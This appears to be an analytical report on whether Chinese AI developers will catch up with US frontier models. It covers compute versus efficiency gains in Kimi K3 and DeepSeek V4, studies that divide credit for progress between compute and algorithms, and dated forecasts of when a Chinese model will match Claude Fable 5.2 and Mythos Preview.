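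K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters can exaggerate the role of compute, because training compute depends on active parameters. An estimate posted with *On Kimi K3* on the forum LessWrong counts the inactive parameters as a source of efficiency and puts the gain from K3's sparse design at six times the effective compute. In a training run with an ideal balance of parameters and tokens, tokens grow in proportion to active parameters, so compute grows with the square of active parameters. Six times the compute therefore corresponds to about 2.5 times the active parameters.

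K3's active size grew at least as fast as its total size. According to the model card, K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, slightly more than K2's 3.2%. The estimate above instead assumes 65 billion active parameters, which would mean that K3 grew mostly in total size.

DeepSeek's smaller models don't fit a general shift towards scale. V4-Flash uses 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than V3's. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model still beat V3.2's on most internal benchmarks. A later version of V4-Flash matched GPT-5.2 Pro two weeks after K3 did. If that version kept the same base model, it reached that level with a quarter of V4 Pro's pre-training compute.

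DeepSeek went further in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that in internal tests, the base model of V4.1-Flash performed on par with V4 Pro's with only 8 to 16 billion active parameters. The number of training tokens is missing, so the saving in training compute could be smaller than the three- to sixfold saving in active parameters.

*JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, provides evidence from outside the companies. Scores correlated with total parameter count across nine open-weight models (r = 0.82), but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to above 0.9. Exams that test knowledge also favour large models, which can store more facts.

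Two models in the study made gains that did not come from size. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points more than K3 with the same number of parameters, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with about twice as many parameters. Moonshot moved towards scale in 2026, while DeepSeek used more compute for V4 Pro and kept improving efficiency in its Flash models.

### Published attempts to divide the credit

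Researchers have estimated how much compute and other factors contributed to progress in language models in general, but not to individual cases in which a Chinese developer caught up with a US model. Their estimates of compute's share at the frontier range from about 40% to over 90%.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard scaling law, in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters N and more data D. They then let each parameter and each token become more effective every year:

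error = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff and D_eff are the effective amounts of N and D. They grow exponentially with the date even if N and D stay the same. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

A factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added, because the errors aren't a simple product. Ho and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, which average the contribution over every possible order. They attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5% to 40% to algorithms. Compute accounted for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, and 93% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3.

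They warn that their method is unreliable over short periods, so it can't show how much compute and algorithms each contributed to a match that took half a year. The two also improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Gundlach and colleagues think part of the apparent algorithmic progress over time may result from scale. The compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1× a year, and some methods save more compute at larger scale. If so, efficiency depends on compute, so the two terms in the logarithmic sum aren't independent, and a developer that lost half its chips would also lose some efficiency.

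Mertens and colleagues come closest to comparing US and Chinese developers. They attribute 80% to 90% of the differences in scores to compute at the frontier, but only 32% among all the models in their data. In that full set, company effects account for another 14%, and 47% is specific to individual models.

They also divided the improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best models in their first and last periods. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5:

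- +2.9 from compute
- +0.7 from shared progress
- +0.3 from the company
- −1.3 from the individual model, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model

The first figure assumes that GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 FLOP to train, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If it took only as much as Grok 4, compute would contribute +2.2. The estimated effect of compute is also smaller when the sample includes only large models from major developers. With that smaller effect and the original estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, compute would contribute +1.7, or about 70% of the improvement.

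Rates of progress from other studies give compute a smaller role. If frontier compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3× to 10×, compute accounts for 41% to 59% of the growth in effective compute. Part of the difference comes from reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues left out of their main analysis. When they included ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

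Commentators on the Chinese cases rarely give numbers for the shares. Cloutier and colleagues credit rivals' ability to work out and replicate new methods, with help from distillation, but don't estimate how much each contributed. scaling01 says only that distillation's share of Chinese progress is greater than zero.

### What could bias the shares

Errors in the compute estimates can raise or lower the result. If GPT-4 took half or twice as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, V3's saving would change from 6.2× to 3.1× or 12.4×. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is even less certain, and V4 Pro's apparent advantage over the trend depends on it.

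Distillation makes efficiency look higher than it is. For example, if distillation added two ECI points to a model's score, this would look like a 1.6-fold efficiency gain, assuming efficiency improves 6× a year. Mertens and colleagues include the influence of teacher models in their company effects, so their estimates don't separate distillation from a developer's own skill either.

The pre-training formula also leaves out the compute developers use to train their own teacher models. Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3 and combined them into one model, according to genaiassembling. DeepSeek did something similar for V4, with separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding.

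It also leaves out the rest of the reinforcement learning, which has grown since R1. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated test computers) to train and evaluate K3, but that number can't be converted into FLOP. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* adds that savings from K3's design went into this training. So part of the efficiency gain became extra compute, which makes efficiency and compute even harder to separate.

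Leaving out reinforcement learning compute could change the conclusion about V4 Pro. If its reinforcement learning took as much compute as its pre-training, DeepSeek's compute saving compared with GPT-5 falls from 6.8× to 3.4×, about what we would expect from progress of 6× a year. The efficiency gain over R1 falls from 3–7× to roughly 1.5–4×, and compute becomes a larger factor than efficiency at most of the assumed rates.

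## What does the record imply for the next US release?

If the next US model to set an ECI record resembles the earlier ones, Chinese developers have slightly better than even odds of matching it within six months. They will probably need longer to match Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, mainly because it started so far ahead of the best Chinese models. A reasonable forecast is a 15% chance that they match it within six months and a 60% chance within a year.

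### The starting forecast

The survival estimate from the 18 earlier records gives these probabilities:

| Time since the US release | Probability of a match | 90% range | Cases that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 1–30% | One match, on the last day that counts |
| 6 months | 56% | 32–78% | Nine matches, one of them a day before the cutoff |
| 12 months | 93% | 69–99% | One failure, GPT-4 |

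Very few cases support the first and last rows. If Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-72B one day later, Chinese developers would have had no match within three months. The only wait of more than a year, for GPT-4, began in 2023. All 15 matches happened before the chip-rental rules and distillation defences of late 2026, and the ranges don't account for them.

The six-month figure is sensitive to small delays. If every match had taken one month longer, the share matched within six months would fall from 56% to 24%. The share matched within 12 months would stay at 93%, and would fall to 71% only if every match had taken five months longer.

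Forecasters should also update their estimates as time passes. Of the records still unmatched after six months, Chinese developers matched an estimated 83% within the next three months, though that figure is based on only six records.

### Adjusting it for Claude Fable 5.2

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the two highest-scoring models on the ECI in mid-November. The next table adjusts the base rate one step at a time. No source publishes the adjusted figures.

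| Step | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 6% | 56% | 93% | 18 records |
| Large US advance | 2% | 39% | 85% | Nine records |
| Distance from the best Chinese model | 1% | 25% | 70% | Projection, then judgement |
| Domain | 1% | 25% | 70% | No change for general ability |
| Chinese base model | 1% | 25% | 70% | Already counted in the distance |
| Chip access | 1% | 20% | 65% | Judgement |
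| Distillation defences | 1% | 15% | 60% | Judgement |

**Size of the advance.** Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 11.5 points above that of Fable 5, released in June. Other US models came out in between, and Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November, so the size of the advance is uncertain, but it was probably more than two points. Chinese developers matched 39% of earlier records of that size within six months. They matched none within three months, but nine cases are too few to justify forecasting a zero chance of a match that soon.

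The size of a US advance is by itself a weak guide to how long Chinese developers will take to match it. The two largest advances in the data were o1-mini and o1, each more than six points above the previous record, and DeepSeek matched them in 130 and 162 days, respectively.

When US developers set the 2025 and 2026 records that have since been matched, the best Chinese model was never more than nine points behind. Kimi K3, the current best Chinese model, is almost 17 points behind Fable 5.2. A Chinese model would have to score 15.7 points higher than K3 to come within one point of Fable 5.2. If Chinese models kept improving at their pace over the 13 months to September 2026, that would happen in late November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2's release. At the faster pace between Kimi K2.5 and K3, it would happen in early May 2027, about six months after the release.

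K3.1 Pro has already closed part of this gap, but how much is disputed. The researcher Sebastian Raschka compares models on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, so changes in method don't affect his results. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on that index. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters 64 days after Fable 5.1 was released, compared with lags of 95 days for K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 on the same index.

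If K3.1 Pro is that close to Fable 5.1 in general ability, the gap between it and Fable 5.2 may be no larger than usual. But its low scores on expert questions and scientific work suggest that it is further behind. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro had 337 points on Raschka's index and Fable 5.2 had 368.

The forecast concerns general ability. A match on a coding test is much more likely, perhaps 40% within three months, although this figure is a judgement based on a few well-known cases. In one, K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index 50 days after Astra's release (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

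ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains why coding is especially easy to copy. A US developer can hide its model's reasoning, but the customer still sees every file the model edits and every test it runs. A rival can collect those actions, check the resulting code automatically and train on whatever works. There is less reason to raise the forecast for cybersecurity, because the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months, reported by NDTV, is close to the usual lag on the ECI.

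**A Chinese base model of similar scale.** K3 and K3.1 Pro have 2.8 trillion parameters. scaling01 relays a rumour that Mythos has about 10 trillion and says several other US companies are working on models of that size. If these claims are right, Chinese developers may need a much larger base model to match Fable 5.2. The contrast between GPT-4 and o1-preview supports allowing for this, but those are only two cases. A smaller base model is also one reason K3 scores lower, so a further reduction for model size would count it twice.

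**Chip access.** The new rental rules can hardly affect a match within three months, because data centres can keep serving their existing Chinese customers until 17 February 2027. They matter more for a new flagship in the second half of 2027. Chinese hardware is unlikely to replace the lost capacity by then. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. No past case shows how many months of delay such a shortage causes, so the five-point reduction is a guess.

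**Distillation defences.** According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found that the top US developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead. IFP used DeepSeek's experiments with small models trained on R1's answers, among other evidence, to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months.

The 13-month figure looks slightly high. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15- to 30-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth 10 to 12 months. The 6.5-month figure is even less certain, because experiments with small models are weak evidence of what a frontier developer gains. ChinaTalk nevertheless thinks the total benefit of following US developers is larger, since followers can also buy the same training data and practice tasks months later for much less.

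If Chinese developers lost all 6.5 months, the base rate for a match within a year would fall from 93% to 43%. A loss that large is unlikely. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, but Anthropic expects attackers to get around its own safeguards. ChinaTalk says researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

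Given these guesses, a forecaster could defend any probability from 5% to 40% that a Chinese developer will match the next US release within six months, and from 35% to 85% that one will do so within a year.

Chinese developers would be more likely to catch up quickly with a small US update than with Fable 5.2. GPT-5 Pro came out two months after GPT-5 and was slightly better, but Qwen 3.6 Plus matched both on the same day, so the wait for GPT-5 Pro was two months shorter. If Anthropic releases a slightly better Fable in early 2027, the Chinese model that matches Fable 5.2 may well match the update too.

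### How published forecasts have done

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the US was six to nine months ahead, according to Axios. He was right on the ECI, where the newest US record that a Chinese model had matched was Gemini 3 Pro, which was 6.4 months old at the start of June and 7.4 months old at the end. His range would be somewhat high as a forecast of how long the next match will take, since nine of the 15 matches took less than six months.

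The following month, Chow (2026) made a less accurate claim in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, writing that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. This was true on the Artificial Analysis index, but Moonshot's K3 was still more than five months behind on the ECI.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese developer would overtake the US frontier on a major leaderboard. *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, also from State of AI Report, requires a Chinese model to be first on a broad ranking such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index and stay there through routine updates. K3's win in front-end coding doesn't count because the category is too narrow.

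The prediction appears to have failed:

- In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), US models lead Arena's ranking throughout, most recently by 1,503 to 1,464.
- K3 reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index in July.
- On 8 October, Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, named Anthropic as the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and Google as the leader on Arena.
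- K3.1 Pro reached fourth place later that month, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Benaich credits DeepSeek-R1 with fulfilling an earlier prediction that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1. R1 beat o1 by 0.6 points on AIME 2024, 0.9 on MATH-500 and 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified. But on the ECI, R1 did not match o1 until R1's May 2025 update. A forecast that a Chinese model will catch up can therefore succeed or fail depending on which tests the forecaster names in advance.

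The other dated forecasts concern Claude Mythos Preview, and none of their deadlines had passed by early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Who reaches Mythos Preview's level | Date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Any Chinese developer | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| scaling01 | Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| scaling01 | Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
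| Elon Musk | A Chinese developer | First quarter of 2027 | None |
| Z.ai's chief executive | Z.ai | Before the first quarter of 2027 | None |

scaling01's three dates can't all be right. If Moonshot gets there in December, a Chinese developer has got there in December, not in March. The contradiction arises because the commentator fitted one trend line to the best Chinese models and separate, steeper lines to the two companies. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty in those lines. They don't allow for a developer that finishes a model but releases it late.

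The scores behind these forecasts have changed too. scaling01 used preliminary values of 155.5 for K3 and 160 for Fable 5. Both are about two points higher in Epoch AI's September edition, so the target for Mythos Preview may have risen about as much as K3's score.

The March date is later than the base rate implies. It is 334 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a longer wait than for any earlier record except GPT-4. The wait is long largely because Mythos Preview was more than 11 points ahead of Qwen 3.6 Plus when Anthropic announced it.

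Z.ai's own deadline is the least likely to be met. In early December, the company had less than four weeks left, and its next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late. Moonshot's date is more plausible, since K3.1 Pro needs an ECI of only about 160 to count as a match.

### How trend lines can mislead

scaling01's trend lines from July 2026 show Chinese models overtaking US models in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and agentic work, but never on the ECI. They also show Moonshot passing Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot was 18 points behind. New tests account for part of that gap, but Moonshot now looks very unlikely to pass Anthropic in February.

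Trends for single companies depend heavily on individual models. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 25 points a year on the ECI, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1. If these trends continued, Z.ai would eventually overtake OpenAI but never Anthropic.

Projecting the wider gap of November 2026 forward would be just as risky. The gap usually grows when US developers release several strong models in a row and shrinks when Chinese developers respond with their own, as DeepSeek did when it released R1 in response to o1-mini.

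AI systems that speed up AI research could make either extrapolation wrong. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. If US efficiency had been growing 6× a year and compute 5×, and AI made only the efficiency gains come 1.9 times as fast, US scores would rise by about 21 points a year instead of 14, compared with about 12 for China. The 21-point figure is probably too high, because experiments also need chips and some of the speed-up is already part of the 14-point trend.

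The same tools could spread quickly. AI research is mostly software work, as ChinaTalk points out, and coding is the skill in which Chinese models are closest to US ones. A Chinese developer could soon have a capable coding agent of its own, but it would have fewer chips to test the agent's ideas on. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending is growing fourfold each year.

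The effect of a US slowdown would also be hard to predict from the record, because Chinese progress depends partly on US releases. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the US. If US companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. The measured wait for a Chinese model to catch up might still get shorter, because it starts when the US model is released.
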